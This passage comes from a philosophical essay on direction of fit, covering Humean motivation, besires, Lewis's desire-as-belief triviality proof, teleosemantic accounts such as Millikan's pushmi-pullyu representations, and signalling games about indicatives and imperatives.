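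They start instead with achievements. An achievement, in their sense, requires the world to be a certain way and the person to be related to that fact in a way that reflects well on her, so success through a lucky guess or a helpful gust of wind doesn't count. An achievement need not be difficult, but each has a corresponding attempt, which may fail.

| Achievement | Attempt | What the achievement requires |
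| --- | --- | --- |
| knowing that something is so | believing it | it is true |
| acting intentionally | intending, in the course of acting | the intended result |
| perceiving | having a perceptual experience | the experience is accurate |
| understanding a subject | having a conception of it | truth, and a grasp of how the facts hang together |
| improvising music | attempting to improvise | rhythmic flow and the like |

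One of their objections to Williamson is that the list has more than two entries. An amateur chess player may know which pieces threaten which and still not understand the position as a grandmaster does. Her failed attempt at understanding is not simply a false belief, so understanding needs its own entry. And if every achievement on one side had a counterpart on the other, improvisation would have a cognitive counterpart, but it is hard to think what that could be.

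This explains what knowledge and action have in common better than the mirror does. Both exclude luck, and so do perception and understanding, which have no obvious partners on the practical side. It also avoids a difficulty raised by Anscombe's practical knowledge, which is that a person who knows what she is doing because she is doing it on purpose has not fitted her mind to an independent fact.

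The alternative is less successful at explaining how knowledge and action differ. Miracchi and Carter say that the shopper's list expresses his aim, while the detective's list expresses his performance, and that this is why we correct the shopper's purchases but the detective's list. That describes the story well, but the detective also has an aim, which is to know what the shopper buys. He can have that aim without having decided in advance what to write, whereas the shopper's aim already specifies butter. "Direction of fit" was meant in large part to capture this difference between an aim that settles what the result should be and one that leaves it to the facts.

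## Can one state have both directions of fit?

To defend the Humean theory of motivation, Michael Smith has to exclude beliefs that also have the direction of fit of a desire. In outline, his argument runs:

1. A person who is motivated to act has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state with a world-to-mind direction of fit.
3. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit.
4. No state has both directions of fit.
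5. So having a belief is never the same as having a goal, and anyone who is motivated must be in some other state too.

The conclusion is consistent with the fact that beliefs often lead people to act. In an example from Law, someone who comes to believe that the building is on fire will immediately be motivated to leave, warn others and call the fire service. Humeans hold only that the belief must combine with a desire, such as the desire to stay alive, to motivate action, and that a person could have the belief without the desire.

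The argument needs a further step to show that the other state is a desire, because hopes and wishes also have a world-to-mind direction. Platts raised this objection, and according to *A State of Besire*, Smith treated it as a minor quibble. A Humean can say that motivation requires a "pro-attitude", which includes desires, hopes and wishes, and still deny that belief alone is enough to motivate.

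David Lewis discusses a harder case in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in a 1999 collection). Your philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane, because you believe that appointing Meane would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean says that this belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that desires can be cold as well as warm, and that nobody said only warm desires can move us. The thought of Meane as a colleague gives you no pleasure, but you do want to hire the best candidate.

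A cold desire to do what is best is hard to tell apart from a belief about what is best. If the only sign of the desire is that you voted for Meane, an anti-Humean can say that "cold desire" is just another name for a belief that motivates. The premise that no state has both directions of fit is supposed to rule out such a belief.

### Why moral judgement is the test case

Most beliefs are poor candidates for having both directions of fit. A film crew that sets a building on fire for a scene believes it is burning, but that belief doesn't make them run. Moral judgements look different. If Ana sincerely concludes that she ought to visit a sick neighbour, that conclusion seems to give her at least some motivation to go, whatever else she wants.

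This creates a conflict between three plausible claims: that moral judgements are beliefs, that they can motivate people by themselves, and that no belief can do so. Some philosophers respond that moral judgements are not beliefs but expressions of desires or similar attitudes. Others say that these judgements motivate only people who already want to do what is right. Anyone who thinks that moral judgements are beliefs that can motivate by themselves must reject the Humean theory. Sinhababu (2008) points out in *A Treatise of Humean Nature* that they cannot accept it even as a contingent truth.

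Philosophers usually call a state that is both belief-like and desire-like a "besire", a term from a 1987 paper by J. E. J. Altham. The best case for besires comes from work on virtue. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argued that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require of her, and that this sensitivity is a form of knowledge. Little's "Virtue as Knowledge" (1997) defends this sort of view against objections from the philosophy of mind.

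Suppose that Ana and another neighbour both know that the sick woman has been alone all week, but only Ana feels that she must visit her. A Humean would say that they have the same belief and different desires. On McDowell's view, the other neighbour has failed to see that the situation calls for a visit, and nobody could fully appreciate this and remain unmoved. This fits how we often try to persuade people. We would tell the neighbour more about the woman's week without first checking that he had a desire we could appeal to.

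Smith objects that any supposed besire is really a belief and a desire, each of which can exist without the other. Depression seems to remove the desire and leave the belief. Ana might become depressed and still judge that she ought to visit her neighbour, but feel no inclination to do it. McDowell's defenders can answer that she still accepts the sentence "I ought to go" but no longer sees the situation as she did. This answer would be more convincing if something besides her lack of motivation showed the change. If she still notices who is lonely and still gives other people good advice about whom to visit, it is hard to say what she has stopped understanding.

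### Both directions towards one proposition

Smith also argues more directly that a besire would be incoherent, because no state could tend both to disappear and to last when a person perceives that not-p.

But as Frost points out, Smith's definitions leave room for a state that disappears like a belief and motivates like a desire. A marathon runner's conviction that she will finish may be an example. It keeps her going at the thirtieth kilometre, and it would disappear if she learned that the organisers had closed the course. People sensibly give up goals they discover they can't achieve, so it seems wrong for a Humean to insist that having a goal requires a state that would survive such news. The better Humean reply is that the runner also wants to finish, and that her conviction wouldn't keep her running if she didn't care. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what motivates runners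 that doesn't follow from the definitions of belief and desire.

*A State of Besire* presents hope as an actual besire. If a self-published novelist who has sold 20 copies hopes to win the Nobel Prize, his hope is groundless, though merely wanting the prize would not be. His hope will tend to vanish when the committee announces another winner. But hope can outlast belief. If Brown's boss tells him that he won't get a raise, Brown will stop believing that he will get one, but he may keep hoping until he sees his next pay cheque. Hope therefore tends to give way to conclusive evidence, as a belief does, but can survive strong but inconclusive evidence, as a desire does.

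Hope also doesn't seem to be just a belief combined with a desire. Vera and Alex each have a lottery ticket. Both want to win, and both believe they might but probably won't. Alex looks forward to the draw and keeps thinking about what he would buy, while Vera refuses to get her hopes up. Only Alex hopes to win, although their beliefs and desires about winning are the same.

This may show that hope is a distinct state, but it is weaker evidence that hope has both directions of fit. Beliefs often survive inconclusive evidence too, so surviving it can't be enough to make a state desire-like. And if Brown doesn't get his raise, he will be disappointed, but he wasn't mistaken to hope for it in the way he would have been mistaken to believe he would get it. Hope is also not much of a problem for Humeans, because people hope only for what they want, and Humeans need to rule out beliefs that motivate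 someone without a desire.

Law argues that, on a normative account, even a state with a single content can have both directions of fit. Suppose he offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage it. You have an epistemic reason to give up the belief, because the evidence is against it, and a prudential reason to keep it. So you ought to give it up and you ought to keep it, but these "oughts" don't contradict each other because they are of different kinds. Law concludes that differences in direction of fit are only differences in which norms apply, and that they are irrelevant to whether the Humean theory is true.

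The belief about pixies in Law's example doesn't itself have both directions of fit. The money gives you a reason to keep the belief. If the belief also had a world-to-mind direction, you would have a reason to get pixies on to the wall, and the money doesn't give you one. Law's general point is better than his example. If the norms for belief are epistemic and the norms for desire are moral or prudential, a Humean can't show that the two sets of norms exclude each other just by pointing out that they require different things.

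Laitinen offers a stronger argument in *Against representations with two directions of fit*. His main target is the double direction that Searle attributed to declarations such as "The meeting is adjourned", but the argument applies to any representation. Suppose a list includes bananas and the basket contains none. If the list had both directions of fit, like a detective's record and a shopping list in one, someone should cross out "bananas" and also put bananas in the basket. The basket would then contain bananas and the list would not include them. Both should then change again, which would restore the original mismatch, so the list and the basket could never match.

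This assumes that both sides change at once. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step to the same side and block each other again, but they can pass if one of them waits. A state with both directions of fit might similarly require each side to change only if the other stays as it is.

Laitinen also says that each direction makes one way of removing a mismatch right and the other wrong, which is a further problem for the view that one state can have both. The detective must not put bananas in the basket to make his record accurate, and the shopper must not cross bananas off her list to make it match the basket. If one list had both directions, each remedy would be both right and wrong. Law could reply that a remedy may be right by one kind of norm and wrong by another. That is consistent, but the person would have no way to remove a mismatch without doing something wrong.

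Some philosophers would defend the double direction of declarations by saying that a genuine declaration always matches the world because it makes itself true. Laitinen answers that bringing something about is different from having a direction of fit. A stone can break a window without having a direction of fit. We can also still ask which side would have to change if a declaration and the world did not match. He reports that Searle himself thinks declarations can fail, and that the fault is sometimes in the representation and sometimes in the world. Laitinen observes that this suggests a declaration expresses two representations, each with one direction.

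### Opposite directions towards different propositions

These arguments don't rule out a state that has one direction of fit towards one proposition and the opposite direction towards another. Price (1989) made this reply to Smith in *Defending desire-as-belief*, and Little used the same idea in her defence of virtue as knowledge. Ana's conviction about her neighbour might have a mind-to-world direction towards the proposition that helping is right and a world-to-mind direction towards the proposition that she helps. Noticing that she is still at home gives her no evidence that helping is wrong, so her conviction can last and motivate her to go. If she learns that her neighbour badly needs to sleep, she may stop thinking that a visit would be right, and may also lose her motivation to go.

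Timothy Williamson's suggestion that desires consist in beliefs has the same structure. As Miracchi and Carter explain it, desiring that p requires fitting the world to the mind with respect to p, but fitting the mind to the world with respect to the proposition that it is good that p.

The fourth premise of the Humean argument is plausible only if it means that no state has both directions of fit *towards the same proposition*. But then the conclusion doesn't follow, because a single state could be both the belief that helping is right and the goal of helping. Humeans can still appeal to cases such as depression to show that someone can have the belief without the motivation. If that works, those cases establish the Humean theory without any help from direction of fit.

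In *Motivational cognitivism and the argument from direction of fit* (2006), Jacobson-Horowitz raises and then rejects another way to close the gap. Even if a state has two directions, perhaps only the dominant one determines its character and function. The dominant direction seems to depend on whether the state is a belief or a desire, not on its content. If so, every belief has a dominant mind-to-world direction and therefore can't motivate anyone.

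Jacobson-Horowitz answers that which direction is dominant depends on what we are asking about the state. A moral belief is satisfied if it is true, so in that respect its mind-to-world direction is dominant. In practical reasoning, however, the reasons a belief provides get their authority from what the belief represents. If Ana believes that she ought to help, the content of her belief makes a demand on her, so the world-to-mind direction is dominant. This explains how a belief could have a practical role without ceasing to be a belief. But the Humean theory is about what actually moves people, and a demand can have authority over Ana without moving her, as when she is depressed.

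### Lewis's proof

If beliefs and desires come in degrees, the idea that desires are beliefs about what is good can be stated much more precisely, as the claim that a rational person desires something exactly to the extent that she believes it would be good. Lewis stated this claim mathematically and proved that it conflicts with a standard theory of rational belief and desire. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, quote his remark that we could equally speak of states with "a double role, being at once beliefs and desires". So Lewis meant his proof to count against besires too.

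Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and let A* be the proposition that it would be good for Meane to get the job. P(A*) is your degree of belief in A*, from 0 to 1. V(A) is how much you desire A, on a scale that also runs from 0 to 1. Lewis's desire-as-belief thesis states that, for every proposition A,

V(A) = P(A*).

This means that if you are 70 per cent sure that appointing Meane would be good, you desire it to degree 0.7. The thesis already uses two propositions, so Price's reply to Smith doesn't protect it.

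Lewis combined the thesis with Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of A is the average value of the different ways in which A could be true. The weight of each is its probability given A:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w).

Here w stands for a complete way the world might be, u(w) is how much you value it, and Σ tells us to add up the results. Lewis also assumed that a rational person updates by conditionalising, which means that after learning E, her probability for any proposition becomes her earlier probability for it given E. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets out the proof in a simple form:

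1. Suppose you learn that A is true. Your new probability for A* is P(A* | A), your old probability for A* given A.
2. Your value for A stays the same, because the weights in Jeffrey's formula were already probabilities given A. Later writers call this assumption Invariance.
3. The thesis holds both before and after you learn A, so V(A) equals both P(A*) and P(A* | A).
4. Therefore P(A* | A) = P(A*). In other words, A and A* are independent, and learning that Meane has the job tells you nothing about whether the appointment would be good.

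A person's beliefs might happen to satisfy this requirement, but learning something new can make them violate it. Suppose A and A* are independent and each has a probability of 1/2. A committee member who knows the outcome and the candidates tells you only that at least one of the two is true.

| Possibility | Before the news | After learning "A or A*" | After also supposing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
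| A and A* are both true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Only A is true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Only A* is true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Neither is true | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total probability of A*** | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1/2** |

After the news, the probability of A* is 2/3, but its probability given A is still 1/2, so A and A* are no longer independent. The contradiction also appears in the values, since your desire for Meane's appointment should rise from 1/2 to 2/3 according to the thesis but stay at 1/2 according to Jeffrey's formula. The formulagives 1/2 because the news excluded only a case in which Meane doesn't get the job, so it didn't change what you should expect if Meane does.

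Hájek and Pettit add that weakening the claim, so that desire is only *nearly* equal to belief about the good or proportional to it, doesn't help, because the two can come to differ greatly. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (Arló Costa, Collins and Levi 1995) concludes that the desire-as-belief thesis can hold only for people who are already certain about things or who have no preferences.

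### What the replies deny

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest denying that Jeffrey's formula measures desire. The formula measures how welcome the news of A would be, which can differ from how much we would gain by bringing A about. A patient may be glad to hear that her doctor has stopped phoning, because that usually means she is well, but blocking the doctor's number wouldn't make her healthier. Causal decision theory instead values A by its expected effects. In that theory, learning A can change the value of A, so Lewis's proof fails. Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the proof may apply only to hyper-idealised rational agents, or that decision theory may be unable to express the anti-Humean view.

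Williams argues that adopting causal decision theory is not an easy way to avoid Lewis's proof. If someone is certain about what depends on what, her causal and evidential probabilities coincide, and a version of the proof applies to her. One formulation of the theory blocks the proof, but he argues that this formulation is objectionable for other reasons.

He thinks it is better to deny that a rational person could learn and conditionalise on just any proposition. Perhaps nobody could learn only "A or A*" without changing some of her views about what is good. People rarely receive information in this form, but the committee member's remark seems intelligible, so this reply needs a principled account of which propositions people can learn in this way.

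In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) describe conditions under which A and A* always stay independent. They divide each possible world into a non-evaluative part, such as who gets the job, and an evaluative part, which specifies what is good. They assume that the probabilities of the two parts are independent and that people learn only non-evaluative facts. "A or A*" mixes the two kinds of proposition, so nobody learns it, and the contradiction does not arise.

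These conditions are very restrictive. If learning about the non-evaluative part of the world never changes someone's beliefs about the evaluative part, she can't learn what is good from a wise friend's advice, because the fact that the friend gave it is non-evaluative. Bradley and List don't claim that the separation is always possible. They say we should give up Invariance if A and A* are correlated, since learning A then unsurprisingly changes how good A seems.

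Bradley and Stefánsson go further in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), arguing that Invariance conflicts with the standard form of the theory Lewis was using. Jeffrey gave the neutral value of zero to any proposition that is bound to be true, because learning it is no news. As you become more certain that Meane has the job, the value of this news moves towards zero, and once you are sure, you can no longer desire it. Plato's Socrates similarly claims in the *Symposium* that people desire only what they don't already have.

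Whether Invariance holds therefore depends on what we keep fixed when someone learns something. Williams's version of the proof keeps the values of complete possibilities fixed, so your value for A doesn't change when you learn that A is true, whereas Jeffrey's convention keeps the value of a certainty fixed, so your value for A becomes neutral. Rejecting Invariance blocks Lewis's proof but doesn't save his original thesis, because Bradley and Stefánsson separately refute every version that recognises only two levels of goodness.

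Hájek and Pettit deny that A* has to be the same proposition in every state of mind. On some theories, what "good" means depends partly on the speaker's attitudes, just as what "here" means depends on where the speaker is. "Meane's appointment would be good" might then express one proposition before the committee member speaks and another afterwards. The new proposition could still have probability 1/2, as Jeffrey's formula requires. Lewis foresaw this move and thought it too easy, because we can always find *some* proposition with the right probability, but nothing would make it the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit reply that the move can be easy and still succeed, and that several serious theories of ethics do make goodness relative in this way. But their reply is not available to anyone who thinks, as McDowell does, that a kind person knows what a situation requires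 of anyone.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that desire should match *expected* goodness rather than the probability of goodness. Suppose a doctor is certain that a mild painkiller would do a patient some good, and thinks that an operation has a 60 per cent chance of saving his life and would otherwise do no good. If her desires matched the probability of goodness, she would prefer the painkiller. Expected goodness also takes into account how good each result would be, so it can favour the operation. Broome's thesis is consistent with decision theory, and he thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans alike should accept it. However, Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases.

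Even a successful reply to Lewis would not refute the Humean theory, because, as Bradley and Stefánsson point out, the desire-as-belief thesis is about what rationality requires. Smith himself allows that rationality may require someone with a certain belief to have a matching desire, as long as the two are separate states. For the same reason, Lewis's proof can't establish the Humean theory. It excludes one exact equation between desires and beliefs, which an anti-Humean need not accept.

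### Gregory's defence of desire as belief

Gregory's view, that to want to do something is to believe that there is a reason to do it, directly challenges the Humean argument. He leaves Lewis's objection aside in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, but his view doesn't commit him to Lewis's equation. He says that both desires and reasons vary in strength, so a natural version of his view would match the strength of a desire to how strong the person thinks the reason is, whereas Lewis's equation matches it to how sure she is that something is good. These can differ, since someone can be quite certain that she has only a weak reason to go for a walk. If she is unsure how strong her reasons are, however, Gregory would still need a rule for combining the possibilities, and something like Broome's expectation is the obvious choice.

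Gregory holds that a desire is a belief about reasons. This single state represents it as true that I have a reason to do something, and represents my doing it as something to be made true. We have two names for the state because "desire" draws attention to its power to motivate and "belief" to its sensitivity to evidence, just as we might call a penknife by different names depending on which tool we meant. This also explains why we can argue people out of what they want. Someone who wants to vote Conservative may stop wanting to if she sees evidence that there is no good reason to do it.

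The view that one state can have both directions of fit also resolves the conflict about moral judgement. Moral judgements can then be beliefs and still motivate people, even if only desires motivate. Smith's premise that only a state with a world-to-mind direction can be a goal can be true, but some beliefs will have that direction too.

Depression and weakness of will seem to be counterexamples. Gregory describes Sally, who knows she has very good reasons to give up smoking but goes on smoking. He replies that Sally does want to stop, which is why her situation is so frustrating, but her desire isn't motivating her enough. Desires can motivate people just as beer can make them drunk, but neither always does. This is a reasonable description of Sally, but it weakens the argument from moral judgement, because a Humean can also accept that beliefs sometimes lead to action and sometimes don't.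 The remaining disagreement is about whether a belief needs a separate desire when it does lead to action, and Sally's case doesn't settle that.

Hunger raises a different problem, because people seem to get hungry whatever they believe about their reasons. Gregory separates the feeling in the stomach from the desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat, and a polite guest may want to eat without feeling hungry. Gregory's view requires only the desire to be a belief about reasons, and people often regard the feeling as a reason to eat.

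The reply works less well for a dog, which wants its dinner but presumably has no beliefs about reasons. If the dog has a state with both directions of fit, it must be something simpler, perhaps like Ruth Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe a situation and direct a response to it.

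## Can biological function settle which direction a state has?

A dog can want its dinner, but it presumably has no intentions about its own beliefs and no beliefs about reasons, so several accounts of direction of fit that might suit people don't suit dogs. A heart is supposed to pump blood and can fail to, although nobody's intentions set that standard. According to teleosemantics, the standards for beliefs and desires have a similar source, because what a state represents depends on its biological function. This function is usually defined as the effect that led natural selection or learning to preserve states or mechanisms of that type.

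### A standard of error without intentions

A heart makes noise as well as pumping blood, but only pumping is its function, because pumping is how hearts helped earlier animals survive. Function depends on this history, not on what a particular organ can do now. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. That function sets a standard the gland fails to meet, but such standards are norms only in a descriptive sense, since it doesn't follow from the failure that anyone ought to do anything about it.

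A theory of representation needs some such standard to allow for mistakes. If a state represented whatever causes it, nothing could ever count as a mismatch. For example, if a small fox made Joan think she was looking at a cat, her state would represent that she was looking at a cat or a small fox, and she would be right.

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) avoids this result by looking at what a representation helps an animal do. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Looking up helps them only if there is an eagle, so the call represents an eagle, even if passing clouds and aeroplanes set it off more often. The same explanation applies inside a single monkey, where the visual system produces a state and the system that controls movement responds to it.

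People can also have beliefs and desires that none of their ancestors had, such as a desire to climb Mount Everest backwards. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, compares these to a chameleon's colours. A chameleon may take on a pattern no chameleon has had before, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism in its skin has the function of matching the animal's surroundings. In the same way, new beliefs and desires get their functions from the mechanisms that form them.

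### How beliefs and desires differ in function

Papineau explains the difference in *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993), starting with desire. On his account, each desire has the biological purpose of producing a certain result, and it is satisfied when that result occurs. Beliefs have no such results of their own, because their job is to help satisfy whatever desires the animal has at the time. A belief's truth condition is therefore the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy those desires, provided any other beliefs involved are true. When Ben goes to the fridge for juice because he believes there is some there, he will get what he wants if the fridge contains juice.

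Papineau has to settle either what satisfies a desire or what makes a belief true before he can explain the other. Actions based on true beliefs satisfy desires, but we can't determine what Ben believes or wants from this principle alone, because it would hold just as well if he wanted milk and believed there was milk in the fridge. Papineau compares the problem to a single equation with two unknowns. He uses biology to settle what satisfies a desire and then works out what makes a belief true. This also avoids Sobel and Copp's complaint that accounts of direction of fit take the difference between truth and satisfaction for granted.

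Millikan similarly calls a representation directive if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it to bring about what it represents. A descriptive representation can guide those mechanisms successfully in the normal way only if a certain condition already holds. For example, her belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help her stay dry, or work out whether Susan has returned it, only if the umbrella is there, and the belief does not have the function of putting it there.

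This contrast doesn't meet Frost's demand for a single relation taken in two orders, because it defines desire by an effect and belief by a background condition. But it handles the case of the man with a passing desire to murder someone better than most normative accounts do. His desire can have a death as its satisfaction condition without giving him any reason to kill. Millikan adds that desire-forming mechanisms are supposed to produce desires whose fulfilment would benefit the organism. The man's desire may therefore come from a malfunctioning mechanism and still be a desire to murder.

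*Pleasure and Desire* argues instead that desires represent how good or bad the options are for the organism, and so have correctness conditions, as beliefs do, and no world-to-mind direction. A craving for sugar would be incorrect if it overstated the value of sugar. This may be true of the evaluation in a craving, but it doesn't remove the original contrast. The evaluation's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the person has any sugar, and the craving may still have the function of getting her some.

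### The bee dance

When a honeybee returns to the hive after finding nectar, it performs a dance that includes a straight, waggling run. The length and direction of the run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar, and other bees respond by flying there. Millikan thinks the dance represents both where the nectar is and where to go. It is directive because its function is to get bees to that place, and descriptive because it can serve this function in the normal way only if there is nectar there. She calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

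Two kinds of mistake are therefore possible. The dance is at fault if it indicates a field with no nectar, but if it indicates the right field and a bee flies to the wrong one, the fault is in the flight. One direction of fit concerns the proposition that there is nectar in the field, and the other concerns the proposition that the bees go there. The objections to a besire with both directions towards the same proposition therefore don't apply to the dance.

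Millikan counts the bee dance as a pushmi-pullyu representation, not simply a description joined to an instruction. The dance leads straight to the flight, without the bee having to learn where the nectar is, remember that it wants nectar and conclude that it should go there. Some evidence suggests that the dance first causes a bee to mark the place on a map in its head. But if the bee uses the mark only to fly there and collect nectar, Millikan counts the mark as pushmi-pullyu too.

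To have separate belief-like and desire-like states, a bee would need to be able to register where the nectar is without setting off, and to have nectar as a goal before it had anywhere to go. It would also need some form of practical inference to combine the two states, since neither would be useful alone. In return, it could store information for later and keep a goal until it found a way to achieve it. It could also use the same information for several purposes, such as going to the flowers when the hive needed nectar and avoiding them when a spider was hunting there.

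An animal with many places to go and many goals also needs fewer states if it represents the two separately. With ten places and four goals, it would need forty signals to cover every combination, but only fourteen separate states, plus the machinery for combining them. That machinery takes time to work and can go wrong. A bee gains nothing from the separation if the only useful response to a signal about nectar is to go and collect the nectar.

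Frogs seem to lack the separation too. Papineau reports that a frog uses one channel of visual information to catch prey, another to avoid obstacles and a third to jump away from threats. Damage to its visual system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others. The frog therefore seems to have no general stock of beliefs that it could use to satisfy whatever desire it has at the moment.

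Millikan suspects that human intentions are also pushmi-pullyu representations. A woman who intends to catch the nine o'clock train needs a state that gets her to the station, and she also needs to know that she will be on the train so she can arrange a meeting at the other end. It would be wasteful for her brain to represent the same journey twice. Here the two directions concern one proposition, which was the difficult case for besires. But the woman needn't change the world and her intention at the same time. She can hurry while there is still time, and give up the intention and rearrange the meeting when there isn't.

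Her evidence for such states in people is indirect. Imagining a movement and performing it use some of the same parts of the brain, and some cells in monkeys' brains fire both when a monkey is about to grasp food and when it sees another monkey do so. This suggests that representing an action and directing one rely on some of the same brain mechanisms, but not that a single state does both.

### Shea's test

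Millikan's account applies most easily where one mechanism sends a signal and another uses it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, wants a definition that also works for brains in which many parts interact. He asks how a state helps explain the system's success at its tasks, which may come from natural selection, from learning or from what has kept the organism alive. In simplified form, his definitions are:

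- A state has the directive content *produce C* if its producing C is part of the explanation of the system's success.
- A state has the descriptive content *C obtains* if C's obtaining when the state occurs is part of that explanation, and this part of the explanation doesn't depend on the state's producing C.

Without the last condition, every instruction would also count as a description. For example, a state that gets an animal to find sugar helps the animal because it then has sugar, but that doesn't make the state a report that the animal has sugar.

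One state can still meet both definitions. When someone raises her right arm, the command that moves the arm also tenses muscles in her legs and pelvis, before her senses could register that the arm has gone up. The command is directive because it raises the arm. It is also descriptive, because it helps her keep her balance by indicating that the arm is about to be up, and it would help just as much if it only detected the coming movement without causing it.

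Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* objects that teleosemantics makes every representation pushmi-pullyu. Even an ordinary belief has to lead to some action to be useful. Its function would then be to produce one of a very long list of actions, which would give it directive content as well. Shea replies that "one of these hundred actions occurs" explains very little about how a system succeeds at its tasks, so it isn't a content on his account. This reply seems right, but it makes direction of fit depend on which explanations we count as good.

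According to Shea, a system with separate descriptive and directive states can still be quite simple. It may be unable to tell when it has reached a goal, rank its goals, or use one representation in both roles. Rats show some of these abilities. If a rat has often seen a light come on just before food arrives, it will learn to do things that turn on the light. A state that used to register the light now seems to represent it as a goal.

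All these accounts make direction of fit depend partly on the past. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of Ben, the copy would walk upstairs and open the window, but on these accounts none of its states would have a function at first. Most people would say that the copy wanted the window open. Shea's account is less extreme than one based only on evolution, because a system begins to acquire functions after interacting briefly with its surroundings. But it still implies that the copy has no desires on its way up the stairs.

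### One signal, two readings

Signalling games, which David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969), show why it can be hard to tell a description from an instruction. Suppose a lookout can see whether rain is coming, but a farmhand can't. The lookout whistles once or twice, and the farmhand either takes cover or keeps working. Rain comes half the time. Each scores 1 if the farmhand takes cover from rain or works in dry weather, and 0 otherwise. The table gives their average scores.

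| Lookout's strategy | One: cover; two: work | One: work; two: cover | Always cover | Always work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One for rain, two for dry | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two for rain, one for dry | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two combinations that score 1 are what Lewis called signalling systems. Each is an equilibrium, because a player who changed strategy alone would do worse. The players can learn to use the whistles in this way without agreeing in advance, just by becoming more likely to repeat whatever has worked.

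Suppose they settle on one whistle for rain. Before the lookout whistles, the probability of rain is 1/2, and so is the probability that the farmhand will take cover. After one whistle, both probabilities are 1. The whistle carries log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit of information about the weather and 1 bit about what the farmhand will do, so "rain" and "take cover" are equally good readings of it. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) describes such meanings as hybrids of assertions and directives, as Lewis had already noticed.

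Teleosemantics would accept both readings of the whistle, as a statement and as an order. If the lookout whistles once under a clear sky, the signal is at fault, but if the farmhand hears one whistle and stays out in the rain, her action is at fault. The whistle is a pushmi-pullyu representation, like the bee dance. Accepting both readings is a problem only if we want to explain how some signals come to be mainly statements and others mainly orders.

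Lewis proposed choosing between the two readings by asking who has to deliberate. The whistle means "rain" if the lookout simply responds to the weather and the farmhand has to decide what to do. It means "take cover" if the lookout decides what the farmhand should do and the farmhand just does it. If both descriptions fit what they do, the signal is neutral.

Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, applies this idea to California ground squirrels. They seem to have one alarm call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the "air" call when a ground predator is already close and the "ground" call when a bird is still far away. Huttegger suggests that the "air" call, used in urgent cases, is an imperative and the "ground" call is an indicative. But the same pattern would fit two indicatives, "danger nearby"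 and "danger in the distance". The squirrels' behaviour shows that the calls don't simply classify predators, but it doesn't show that either call is an imperative.

Huttegger then let each player also choose whether to deliberate. In one state of the world, the players succeed only if the sender deliberates and the receiver doesn't, while in the other, only the receiver must deliberate. Each player now has sixteen strategies. In simulations, populations always reached one of the two equilibria in which the players communicate perfectly and the right one deliberates in each state. In these equilibria, one signal is an imperative and the other an indicative.

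In a more forgiving version, the players score 1/2 if the act is right but the wrong player deliberates. Simulated populations reached each of the two best equilibria about 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining runs, they reached equilibria in which the same player always deliberates, so both signals are of the same kind. The models show that statements and orders could evolve from a division of labour, but the payoffs already specify who should deliberate in each situation.

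Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that the signals in Huttegger's model still carry perfect information about both the state and the act. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) describes Zollman's own model, which has one sender and two receivers who need to do different things. Suppose Ana and Ben both work on the farm. When it rains, Ben clears the drains and Ana takes cover. When it is dry, Ana works in the field and Ben rests indoors. The lookout can signal to them separately.

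| Weather | What they should do | Signals at an assertive equilibrium | Signals at a directive equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | Ana in, Ben out | one whistle to both | one to Ana, two to Ben |
| Dry | Ana out, Ben in | two whistles to both | two to Ana, one to Ben |

At the assertive equilibrium, one whistle always means that it is raining, but Ana and Ben respond to it differently, so it carries perfect information about the weather but not about the act. At the directive equilibrium, whoever hears one whistle goes in, whatever the weather, so it carries perfect information about the act but not about the weather.

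This breaks the tie without mentioning deliberation, but only if we ignore who hears the whistle. At either equilibrium, a whistle *to Ana* still goes with both rain and Ana's going in. Zollman's model shows how a signal can come to have a common meaning for several people who have different things to do, but the original ambiguity remains when we consider only one receiver.

Chen also points out that in Zollman's model the signals at an equilibrium are either all indicative or all imperative. Chen's own game has two-part messages. One part indicates a fact, and the other marks whether that fact settles what the receiver should do or whether she must also consider something only she can see. Chen interprets the mark that the fact is enough as imperative and the other mark as indicative. In simulations of learning, the parts had these separate roles in about a third of the runs that reached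 a successful equilibrium. But a message that settles what to do may still be a description. A shout of "Fire!" may leave no doubt about what to do, but it is still false if there is no fire.

### Which side is selected to improve the match?

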